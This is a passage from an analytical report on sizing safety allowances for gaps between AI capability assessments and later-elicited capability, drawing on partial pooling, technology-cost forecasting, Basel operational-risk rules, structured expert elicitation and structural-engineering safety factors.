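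The list has serious weaknesses as a reference class. Many entries are only lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often knew only that a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one. Converting scores into computation is also unreliable. For one model that Google had fine-tuned on mathematics, a direct comparison gave a gain above 67x, while the straight-line method gave 1,700x. Researchers also tend to publish benchmarks on which their method does well. And where a plain model can't do the task at all, as with many tasks for AI agents, the gain is undefined, so some of the systems that matter most for hacking can't be measured this way.

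A larger problem is that most of the gains were measured against a fairly plain model, while safety testers already use the standard enhancements. The relevant cases are those in which researchers improved on a strong baseline. One is the step-by-step verifier, with a gain of about 8x. Another is a set of techniques that DeepMind added to AlphaCode, an already elaborate programming system, for a gain of about 6x. This leaves about two cases that best resemble a safety assessment, and their gains are among the smallest on the list.

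Later work has improved the categories more than the data. Goemans and colleagues separate gains from extra computation during use, gains from the system around a model, and gains from restricted assets such as classified data, which developers can't test because they don't have them. They also suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which would let an analyst define a class of comparable cases for each type of attacker. They still call for better metrics, so nothing has fully replaced the 2023 list.

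### Borrowing from a wider group

An analyst doesn't have to choose between a narrow class and a broad one. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of similar books and predicts that its sales will be in the top 5%. Since sales are hard to predict, the best forecast lies somewhere between that figure and the average for such books. Partial pooling applies the same idea to groups. It moves a small group's average towards the average of all the groups, and moves it further when the group has fewer cases:

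estimate = *w* × (the group's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the average across groups)

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *v*/*b*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the group, *v* is the variance of cases within a group and *b* is the variance of the groups' true averages. If groups differ little, *b* is small and the estimate relies mostly on the wider average.

Suppose a developer has 12 gaps from cyber assessments, with a typical size of 5x, and two from biology, 1.25x and 3.2x, with a typical size of 2x. On the base-10 logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.3 within each group and 0.2 between the groups' true averages, so the ratio of the variances, *v*/*b*, is 0.09/0.04, or 2.25. Biology's own record gets a weight of 2/4.25, or 47%, and cyber's gets 12/14.25, or 84%. The average across the two groups, weighted by how precisely each is known, is 3.6x. Partial pooling raises biology's typical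 gap from 2x to 2.7x and lowers cyber's from 5x to 4.7x.

| How the analyst treats the two biology gaps | Typical gap | Allowance for a 5% chance of exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| Uses them alone | 2.0x | about 340x |
| Keeps their average but borrows the scatter | 2.0x | 8x |
| Borrows the scatter and partially pools the average | 2.7x | 10x |
| Treats all 14 gaps as one group | 4.4x | 14x |

Almost all of the benefit comes from using the scatter from other cases, because two cases give very little information about how much gaps vary. Structural engineers do something similar when they take the scatter of a material's strength from earlier tests.

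The estimate of *b* is weak because two groups provide only one difference to base it on. If the standard deviation between groups were 0.1 instead of 0.2, biology's typical gap would be 3.5x, and if it were 0.5, the gap would be 2.2x. Pooling can also lower an allowance that should stay high. If a group had two gaps with a typical size of 10x and the wider class averaged 3x, pooling at the same weight would shrink the group's estimate to about 5x. That would be right if the two gaps were flukes, but dangerous if the domain really is different. A cautious developer could let pooling raise the allowance for a group with few cases but not lower it.

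### Fifty-three technologies and one error distribution

The best evidence for borrowing comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who wanted to know how far to trust a forecast based on a short price record. Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with a trend:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + μ + noise

The trend μ is the average yearly change, and the noise has a standard deviation *K*. A surprise in one year carries over into all later years, so errors accumulate. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last *N* yearly changes and looks *L* years ahead, the variance of the error is

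*K*² × (*L* + *L*²/*N*)

The *L* term comes from accumulated noise, and the *L*²/*N* term comes from error in the estimated trend. The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, so the scaled errors should follow Student's t distribution. For a forecast one year ahead, this is the same calculation as the predictive bound for five invented gaps, so the study is a large test of that method on real data.

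Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each one, they went back to a past year, used only the five preceding cost changes, and forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead. That gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated scatter and adjusted for the distance ahead, so that all the errors were comparable and could be combined.

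The simple model understated the average squared error by a factor of about two, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. If the same were true of AI forecasts, the 18x allowance from the five invented gaps would rise to about 36x. The combined errors fit the predicted distribution well once the model let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next year's change, with the same carry-over for every technology. That fit is somewhat flattering, because the carry-over value, 0.63, was chosen to match the size of the errors, and a value estimated from the individual series, 0.25, did not fit. The paper leaves open whether the model is correctly specified.

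Data from the other technologies showed how wide the error bars on each technology's forecast should be, but did not change the forecast itself. Six years of data on one technology are not enough to establish that width. For an AI allowance, the width is more useful to borrow than the forecast.

AI capability does not fit the study's assumptions very well, though. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. In the baseline of Anthropic's 2026 policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. The units differ, but AI would probably lie outside the range of the sample. Forecasts of technology costs also improved with more years of past data, up to the 16 that the study could test well, as one would expect if trends were stable. METR's longest trend, by contrast, proved too slow. When the cost forecasts were wrong over long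 periods, progress had usually been slower than predicted, which is the safer error for an allowance.

Even prices are hard to compare over time. Farmer and Lafond note that a television from one decade is not the same product as a television from another, and AI benchmarks change much faster than televisions did. But they also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable, almost in proportion. If that holds for AI, a developer whose models start to improve twice as fast should widen the error bars on its growth forecast as well as raise the forecast.

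It might also help to measure errors per unit of input instead of per year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's assumption that capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computation and research effort rise gradually. The assumption places no limit on how fast capabilities could advance in calendar time, because AI may speed up research. If it is right, errors per unit of input could be stable even while errors per year are not. As a precedent from technology forecasting, Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison in which forecasts based on cumulative production did about as well as forecasts based on time.

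### How banks lost permission to fit the tail

Banks have already tried to set allowances for rare losses, as a developer would have to do for rare gaps. Rules that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed in 2004 let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk, which is the risk of loss from fraud, failed systems, legal penalties and similar events. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability. Since no bank had a long enough record of such losses, each had to combine at least five years of its own loss data (three at first) with data on losses at other banks, experts' scenarios, and information about its business and controls.

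The banks' own data could contribute little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a bank records 25 sizeable losses a year. When losses are heavy-tailed, a one-in-a-thousand-year total comes mostly from one enormous loss, so the bank needs to estimate the size that only one loss in 25,000 exceeds. Ten years of records contain 250 losses. If large losses follow a power law in which a loss twice as big is half as common, and the bank fits the curve to its 25 largest, its estimate could easily be 20 times too high or too low.

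A hundred such banks would have 25,000 losses between them, and pooling those losses would let the same method get within a factor of about 1.4, but only for a bank that resembles the average of the pool. A small lender and a global investment bank don't face the same lawsuits, so each bank had to decide which outside losses were relevant and how to scale them. Those decisions could change the result more than the data did, and a bank could serve its shareholders by making choices that let it hold less capital.

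In March 2016 the committee proposed to withdraw the method. It said the models were complex and banks' practices varied too widely for their results to be comparable, which had weakened confidence in reported capital. When it adopted the reform in December 2017, it added that some banks had held too little capital to cover their losses in the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and poor controls had shown how hard operational risk was to model.

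This counts heavily against fitting a 0.1% allowance from pooled AI gaps. Developers have far fewer cases than banks had, and they also benefit from a smaller number. It counts less against borrowing as such, because the replacement still borrows. It sets a standard charge from the size of a bank's business and multiplies it by

ln(*e* − 1 + *r*^0.8)

where *e* is about 2.718 and *r* compares the bank's average losses over ten years with what is normal for its size. A bank with normal losses has *r* = 1 and a multiplier of 1. If its losses are twice the norm, the charge rises by only 24%, and if they are half the norm, it falls by 17%. The bank's own record therefore moves the result a little way from the industry's, much as in partial pooling, and it enters only as an average, which ten years of data can estimate far better than a tail. Regulators may also switch the multiplier off, as the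 European Union and the United Kingdom have done.

An AI regulator could use this structure by setting a standard allowance and adjusting it modestly for each developer as data on that developer's own gaps accumulate. It would first need the industry-wide figure, and calculating that would require data on gaps that developers now keep private.

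## Can expert judgement stand in for missing data?

Experts can give a reasonable estimate of the typical assessment gap, but not a reliable estimate of how large a rare gap could be. A regulator that cannot see companies' private records could ask experts for the industry-wide figure it needs. But most experts judge their own uncertainty badly, so the regulator would have to test them on cases with known outcomes, and few such cases exist for AI.

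### Asking the question

Structured elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely. Analysts have since used such methods in volcanology, public health, ecology and investment banking.

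The analyst starts by defining the target question so precisely that everyone would accept the answer if it became known. For AI, the analyst might ask how far the best score on a certain hacking test, six months after a model's release, will exceed the score in the developer's assessment. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise asking about quantities that experts already work with, because converting them into other quantities takes mental effort. That is a reason to ask about test scores instead of effective compute, although the analyst would then have to convert the scores into effective compute and accept the error this adds.

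One or two specialists who will not sit on the panel try out the questions and point out ambiguities. The panel then practises expressing uncertainty, because experts often make elementary mistakes, such as putting a one-in-twenty chance on a percentage falling below 0%. For each question, every expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The true answer should be equally likely to fall above or below the 50th, which is the median, and should lie between the other two 90% of the time. The analyst then combines the answers into one distribution and documents every step.

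### Scoring experts on known answers

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed what is now called the classical model. It gives more weight to experts who have judged uncertainty well on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts do not know.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the bins in shares of about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. To measure how far the actual shares differ from these, the analyst calculates

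2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the actual share in a bin, *p* is the expected share, and Σ adds up the four bins. The result is 0 for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfect judge of uncertainty would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst finds it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how such results vary by luck when the questions are independent.

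The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes a background range that contains all the plausible answers, and calculates

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

where *r* is the share of the background range that lies in each bin. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the background range scores 0.

Suppose the seed questions concern ten past assessment gaps, which turned out to be 1.3x, 2x, 3x, 3.5x, 3.8x, 4.3x, 4.7x, 8x, 15x and 30x. The gaps and experts are invented, and each expert gives the same answer to every question to keep the arithmetic short. Expert A's percentiles are 1.6x, 4x and 25x, and Expert B's are 3.2x, 4x and 5x. The background range runs from 1x to 100x on a logarithmic scale.

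| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Misfit, 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their two scores. B's forecasts are six times as informative as A's, but B's calibration score is more than 400 times lower, so B's product is much smaller. In real panels too, experts' information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while their calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The analyst also ignores any expert whose calibration score falls below a cutoff, chosen to give the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, so B would probably get no weight.

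Scores based on ten questions are crude. The highest possible score is 0.83, because ten answers can't split into shares of exactly 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. In Hanea and Nane's example, an expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.39 when four of the medians change slightly and the 90% ranges stay the same. They recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good instead of ranking experts by small differences.

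The allowance also depends on how the analyst averages the forecasts. With A and B weighted equally, averaging their probability distributions gives a 95th percentile of about 23x, close to A's own 25x. Averaging their 95th percentiles instead gives 11x, which two of the ten gaps exceed. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that forecasts made by averaging percentiles failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

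### Seeking agreement or preserving disagreement

The Sheffield method, which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, uses discussion instead of scores. Each expert first writes down a judgement privately. A facilitator then shows the group all the judgements, and the experts explain their reasons. They agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion, without having to give up their own opinions.

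Discussion can bring out evidence that three percentiles leave out. A tester might explain that a model scored low because the harness deleted its reasoning. But in their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke warn that a group can fail to overcome its own dynamics, and a panel with several members from one company would be especially vulnerable to this. Supporters of simpler methods also doubt the value of scoring experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the objection that weights based on scores are uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

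Nuclear engineers developed another approach to estimating earthquake hazard. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates for the same nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. American nuclear authorities and the power industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why, and in 1997 it published guidelines for such studies. A study that follows them is meant to represent the centre, body and range of informed specialists' views. In the most thorough studies, which can take years, some specialists present data or argue for particular models at a series of workshops, and a separate team of evaluators weighs the arguments and builds the final distribution. A review panel follows the work from the start.

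Suppose half the specialists think the typical assessment gap is 2x and the other half think it is 10x. A Sheffield panel would try to agree on one distribution, which might be wide or have two peaks. A SSHAC team would keep both views as weighted branches of a calculation, even if no single specialist held the combined view. Cooke's method would give more weight to whichever group had done better on the seed questions. For an AI allowance, the SSHAC approach has the advantage that it lets a regulator see how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement, but it doesn't test whether either group can judge uncertainty.

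### Does weighting by performance work?

Testing matters because most professional experts are poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review covers 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to March 2015, in which experts answered between 7 and 17 seed questions. Of the 320 experts, 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Experts are also poor at predicting which of them will do well. In six panels that other researchers studied, experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance.

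One of the studies estimated the damage that invasive species cause in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. An equally weighted combination of their answers scored 0.044, and the classical model, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.93. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted combination's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

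Those scores come from the same questions that set the weights, so they are not an independent test. In 2017, Colson and Cooke instead divided each study's seed questions into a training set and a test set in every possible way. They calculated the weights from the training questions and scored the combination on the test questions. Their main comparison used 80% of the questions for training, so a typical study with ten seed questions had eight for training and two for testing.

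On this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of such a result would be about 0.001. But the average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to 1.4 on the test questions. In one study from San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every training set size.

Performance weighting did better overall on the test questions because it gave narrower ranges. Its forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since calibration scores often vary by factors of thousands between experts. But an allowance has to cover large gaps, so a developer gains little from a narrower range unless it is also reliable. Equal weights may be the safer choice for a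 panel that has already excluded the worst judges.

Other researchers have disagreed about the method since 2008, when Robert Clemen tested it by removing one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses of this kind, by Lin and Cheng, reached opposite conclusions. Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test against his method. For example, suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. If their weights depend on how well they predicted the results, they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head instead gives the missing head the same 32% chance.

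The split-sample test avoids most of this problem but still judges Cooke's method by Cooke's own score. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that comparing methods by the formula that sets the weights may automatically favour those weights. An earlier study of Cooke's method provides some evidence from a different measure, how close the median is to the truth. Across 75 million predictions on held-out questions, the performance-weighted median was closer than the equally weighted one in 74%. Those predictions reuse 62 studies in many ways, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, and a good median does not guarantee a good 95th percentile.

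### The record of AI forecasters

No public record compares companies' own forecasts, such as Anthropic's informal ones, with results, so the best evidence comes from outside forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how well models would do in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The median forecast was 14%, but a model scored 33%.

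The institute's panel also gave a median forecast that the best model at the end of 2026 would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. By 8 May, a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If that length then doubled every seven months, the slow pace that METR first reported, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, almost double the forecast.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems rapidly taking over AI research, and progress since then has been slower than in the scenario. Overestimating is the safer error when setting an allowance for capability growth.

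These two examples are too few to show that AI experts are systematically biased. Even a well-calibrated expert's median should be too low half the time, so if forecasts are independent, two low medians in a row have a one-in-four chance and five in a row have about a 3% chance. The two forecasts above are probably not independent, because general progress in AI affects both programming scores and task lengths. To judge the experts' uncertainty, we also need their 5th and 95th percentiles. For an expert with a median of 14%, a 95th percentile of 40% would have allowed for the outcome, but 20% would not.

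### Seed questions for assessment gaps

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the target question and by whether their answers lie in the future. The table applies their ranking to AI.

| Kind of seed question | A possible example | Hanea and Nane's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, future answer | How far will an outside team raise this model's hacking score in the next month? | Most desirable |
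| Same subject, past answer | How far did a second team raise an older model's hacking score, in results that nobody has published? | Reasonably desirable |
| Related subject, future answer | How much will a second harness change a new model's score on puzzle games? | Reasonably desirable |
| Related subject, past answer | How wrong was an old forecast of the cost of DNA sequencing? | Last resort |

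The best seed questions ask about results that don't exist yet, so no expert can already know or look up the answer. They could come from harness comparisons that outsiders can run on public models. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a panel that meets for a day or more and answers up to 35 target questions. ARC Prize's best runs of Astra cost about $45,000 for the two harnesses together, so 15 comparisons at that price would cost about $675,000. Comparisons on cheaper models would cost less.

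Seed questions could draw on private results without making them public. Hanea and Nane suggest that confidential reports on salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces could supply such questions. The EU's AI Office could similarly use pairs of assessments from companies' reports and show the answers only to the analyst who scores the panel, if its confidentiality rules allow this. A company's employees could not answer questions drawn from its own reports, since they might know the results.

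The seed questions should also be varied. The classical model's score assumes that whether one answer exceeds an expert's median doesn't help predict whether the next one will. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated experts whose stated uncertainty was exactly right but whose seed questions shared a common cause. Only 5% of these experts should have scored below 0.05 on the usual score, but in the worst case 68% did. In three real studies with related questions, 18 to 21 seeds gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

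Calleo shows that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 that the expert could not have predicted, no number of them counts for more than about 15 independent ones. If a new harness or faster progress enlarged many assessment gaps at once, almost every answer would exceed almost every expert's median, and even experts who had judged the uncertainty correctly would get low scores. Calleo explains that one set of results is not enough to separate an expert's bias from a surprise that affected all the questions. Using seeds from different companies, years and kinds of test would reduce the problem.

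Even independent seeds are a weak test of how well an expert allows for large gaps. Suppose an expert's 95th percentiles are too low, so that 15% of gaps exceed them instead of 5%. With 15 seeds, there is still a 32% chance that at most one gap will exceed them, which is about as many as a perfectly calibrated expert would have. Most panels could therefore identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, but not an expert whose 95th percentiles are slightly too low.

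### Experts with a stake

Employees of AI developers know most about what their tests missed, but their companies gain from a small allowance because it delays costly safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable" and warn that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. The same incentive applies to estimates of what tests missed.

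In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to comment on 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and evaluated, that companies may underestimate risks to stay below them, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also agreed that thresholds should be justified and should account for uncertainty, but not on how to justify a specific threshold. The survey did not ask for percentiles or test participants on seed questions, so its results can guide the design of an expert panel but cannot supply an allowance.

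Cooke's scoring only partly solves the problem of insiders. Over many seed questions, experts get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. But the target question does not affect their score, so an insider could answer the seeds honestly, earn a large weight and then understate the gap in the target question. Panels can make this riskier by recording each forecast and checking it after the next full assessment. An insider who repeatedly forecast small gaps that turned out to be large would lose weight on later panels. This takes years, though, and someone who leaves the company would no longer have to worry about it.

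The SSHAC division of roles seems the best protection. Insiders would present their data and explain which methods had raised scores in the past, but independent evaluators would set the percentiles. Insiders could also help write seed questions, but Hanea and Nane's rule would then bar them from answering. If insiders' own percentiles are too valuable to leave out, the panel could publish its allowance with and without them, so that a regulator can see how much it depends on people with a stake.

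### Adding an opinion to five gaps

An analyst can combine an expert's opinion with data by treating the opinion as a Bayesian prior. The five invented gaps had a mean of 0.521 on a base-10 log scale (3.3x) and a standard deviation of 0.312. Suppose an expert believes the typical gap is 5x (0.699 on the same scale), with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expert is then 90% sure that the typical gap lies between 1.1x and 23x.

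The combined estimate is an average of the two means, weighted by their precision:

(*m*₀/τ² + *n* × *m*/*s*²) / (1/τ² + *n*/*s*²)

Here *m*₀ and τ are the expert's mean and standard deviation, and *m*, *s* and *n* are the mean, standard deviation and number of the observed gaps. The expert's mean gets a weight of 1/0.4² = 6.25 and the data's mean gets 5/0.312² = 51.4. The combined estimate is 0.540, or 3.5x. The expert's opinion gets 11% of the total weight, about as much as 0.6 of one observed gap. An expert with a standard deviation of 0.1, who is 90% sure that the typical gap lies between 3.4x and 7.3x, would move the estimate to 4.4x. Most professional experts give ranges that are too narrow, so an analyst should have evidence from seed questions before giving an opinion that much weight.

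The formula assumes that the true standard deviation of the gaps is known, but from five gaps we can only estimate that it is between 0.19 and 0.90. The table shows the combined estimate for different values in that range, assuming that gaps are lognormal.

| Assumed standard deviation of the gaps | Typical gap | Allowance for a 5% chance of exceedance | Allowance for a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
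| 0.2 | 3.4x | 7.7x | 16x |
| 0.312 | 3.5x | 12.5x | 39x |
| 0.5 | 3.7x | 28x | about 170x |
| 0.9 | 4.1x | about 145x | about 3,400x |

The typical gap barely changes, while the 5% allowance grows by a factor of about 19 and the 0.1% allowance by a factor of more than 200. An expert's opinion about the typical gap cannot narrow the range of allowances much, so the analyst has to ask separately how much gaps vary from case to case. An expert who says "5x, give or take a factor of 2.5" could mean uncertainty about the typical gap or the scatter of individual gaps.

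Suppose the expert now estimates the scatter at 0.4, and the analyst gives this opinion the same weight as the estimate from the data. The combined standard deviation is 0.36. If the analyst leaves out the expert's opinion about the typical gap, the predictive allowance at 5% is 18x, the same as from the data alone, because the larger scatter cancels out the gain in confidence. An expert estimate of 0.2 would give an allowance of 11x, and an estimate of 0.6 would give 31x.

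The expert's opinion makes a much bigger difference at a 0.1% chance of exceedance, where adding the estimate of 0.4 cuts the predictive allowance from about 930x, based on the data alone, to about 195x. The reduction comes only from the analyst's greater confidence about the scatter, with a lognormal shape still assumed. By the rule of three, confirming that the next gap has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding 195x would take about 3,000 independent cases, with none exceeding it.

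## How did structural codes set safety factors when their data were thin?

Structural engineers set most of their safety factors by working out how safe existing designs were and choosing factors that would keep new designs about equally safe. They had reasonable measurements of how loads and strengths vary, but too few relevant failures to show how often a given factor would prove too small. The method needs a practice that people already accept, which AI developers may not have. Engineers also trust the failure probabilities it produces only for comparing designs.

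### From one factor to several

For much of the twentieth century, engineers covered every uncertainty with a single number. They calculated the stress that the expected load would cause and kept it below a fixed fraction of what the material could bear. Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues listed typical American fractions in the National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a proposal for the national standard on building loads. The limit was 0.66 of the yield stress for steel beams and 0.2 to 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, defect-free samples for timber, which amounts to safety factors of about 1.5 and 4 to 5. Committees had chosen the fractions based on the profession's sense of how much each material varied.

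A single safety factor makes some structures safer than others. Suppose a heavy concrete slab roof and a thin folded-plate roof have to carry the same snow. Engineers can predict the weight of a roof much better than they can predict snow. Most of the load on the heavy roof is its own weight, so the same safety factor leaves it less likely to fail than the light one.

A single safety factor is most dangerous when one load counteracts another. In one of the report's examples, the weight of a tower presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one side upwards with 500. The net pull is 100, half of the 200 that the material can withstand, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by 20%, the upward pull becomes 600 and the net pull reaches the material's limit of 200. Engineers have attributed the failure of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge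 in England to this effect.

Partial factors deal with this by giving each source of uncertainty its own multiplier. The designer checks that

φ*R* ≥ γ₁*Q*₁ + γ₂*Q*₂ + …

where *R* is the calculated strength, the *Q*s are the loads, φ is a factor of at most 1 and each γ is usually above 1. The American concrete code of the 1970s required 0.9*R* to be at least 1.4*D* + 1.7*L*. Here *D* is the dead load, meaning the weight of the structure itself, and *L* is the live load from people and their belongings, which is harder to predict. An allowance for AI capability that treats elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and capability growth separately has a similar form.

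Splitting the factor let engineers use data on each source of uncertainty, but it did not determine what the numbers should be. Committees had picked 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 largely by judgement too.

### Why failures could not supply the numbers

Structures built to a good code fail so rarely that engineers could learn little about any one rule by counting failures under each safety factor. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, recommends a reliability level for beams and other members of ordinary buildings that corresponds to a failure chance of about 1 in 770,000 a year. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 2.3 million years of service without a failure, added up over many members. A country has enough beams for that, but they differ in material, age, load and design.

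Failures often have causes that the factors do not cover. BSI notes that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which partial factors leave out. If a building collapses because a contractor omitted some reinforcement, engineers learn almost nothing about whether the factor on live load should be 1.5 or 1.7.

After the Second World War, American and British engineering institutions set up committees to find a more rational basis for structural safety. Each included at least one person with a background in aircraft design, a field that had begun to treat loads and material properties as random quantities. The British committee reported in 1955 and the American one in 1956. If engineers knew the distributions of load and strength, they could calculate the probability of failure by multiplying the chance of each possible load by the chance that the strength is lower,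 then adding up the results.

In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), Galambos called fully probabilistic design "as yet an unattainable ideal" because complete distributions did not exist even for common quantities such as the yield stress of steel, and engineers might never fully know the effects of fabrication and construction errors. A structure fails when an unusually high load meets an unusually low strength, so calculating the probability of failure depends on the tails of both distributions, where there are fewest measurements.

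### The reliability index

The reliability index, written β, avoids the need for complete distributions. It measures the distance between average strength and average load in units of their combined scatter. In the version that Ravindra and Galambos used for American steel design,

β = ln(*R*/*Q*) / √(*r*² + *q*²)

where *R* and *Q* are now the average strength and average load, and *r* and *q* are their scatters. Scatter here means the standard deviation divided by the average, so a scatter of 0.10 means that a typical deviation is about 10%. A larger ratio of strength to load raises β, and more scatter in either lowers it.

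If load and strength are both lognormal with small scatter, β converts directly into a probability of failure. For other distributions, the conversion is only a convention. A β of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 44, 3 to about 1 in 740, and 4 to about 1 in 32,000.

The index's value depends on which formula the engineer uses, a weakness that Ellingwood and his colleagues illustrated with one steel beam. The beam's average strength was 1.8 times a fixed load, and the scatter was 0.10 in its yield stress and 0.05 in its cross-section. The logarithmic formula gave an index of about 5.25. An older formula, which divides the difference between average strength and average load by the standard deviation of that difference, gave 3.97. If we convert both into probabilities, the beam's chance of failure is 1 in 13 million by the first formula and 1 in 28,000 by the second.

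They therefore used a method that gives the same answer however the engineer writes the condition for failure. It expresses every variable as a number of standard deviations from its average and finds the combination of values nearest to the averages at which the beam would fail. The distance from the averages to that point is the index, which for this beam is 5.14. The method also gives the partial factors, each of which is a variable's value at that point divided by its value in the code.

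### Calibrating to existing practice

By the 1970s, several groups were using the index to carry the safety level of old codes into new ones. In Canada, Siu, Parimi and Lind published a practical approach to code calibration in 1975. In Britain, the construction research body CIRIA addressed the subject in its Report 63 in 1977. The American study of 1980 covered most building materials.

The researchers began with typical members that complied with the codes of 1979, such as beams, columns and walls. They varied the proportions of dead load, live load, snow, wind and earthquake, because a design's reliability depends on the mix. Then they calculated each design's reliability index for a 50-year period.

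| Member under the 1979 rules | Main loads | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | Weight and occupancy | 2.5 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | Weight and occupancy | 2.8 |
| Steel beam | Weight and snow | 2.9 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | Weight and snow | 3.1 |
| Concrete column with ties, failing in compression | Weight and occupancy | 3.4 |
| Concrete beam failing in shear, minimum reinforcement | Weight and occupancy | 2.0 |
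| Laminated timber beam | Weight and occupancy | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Brick wall, inspected during construction | Weight and occupancy | 7.4 |
| Same brick wall, not inspected | Weight and occupancy | 4.7 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Weight, occupancy and earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Weight, occupancy and earthquake | 1.5 |

Next they chose targets close to the values they had found. The targets were 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. Many beams and columns already had an index between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession generally agreed those designs were satisfactory.

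The last step was to find the factors that came closest to the targets. For each situation, they calculated the strength that would give exactly the target index, and the strength that a simple rule with fixed factors would require. They then looked for the factors that minimised

Σ *p* × (strength needed for the target − strength required by the rule)²

where *p* is the weight of each situation. For steel beams, the case in which live load is twice the dead load had a weight of 35%. For concrete beams, which are heavier, the largest weight (45%) went to the case in which live load is half the dead load.

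The result was a short list of rules. A member's strength, multiplied by its own reduction factor φ, had to exceed 1.2*D* + 1.6*L* for dead and live load, and 1.2*D* + 1.3*W* + 0.5*L* when wind, *W*, was the main threat. Where the wind acts against the weight, as in the tower, the rule was 0.9*D* − 1.3*W*, which counts only 90% of the weight. The index of steel beams had ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 across a set of common load combinations under the old rules. Under the new rules, with φ at 0.85, it ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 across a similar set.

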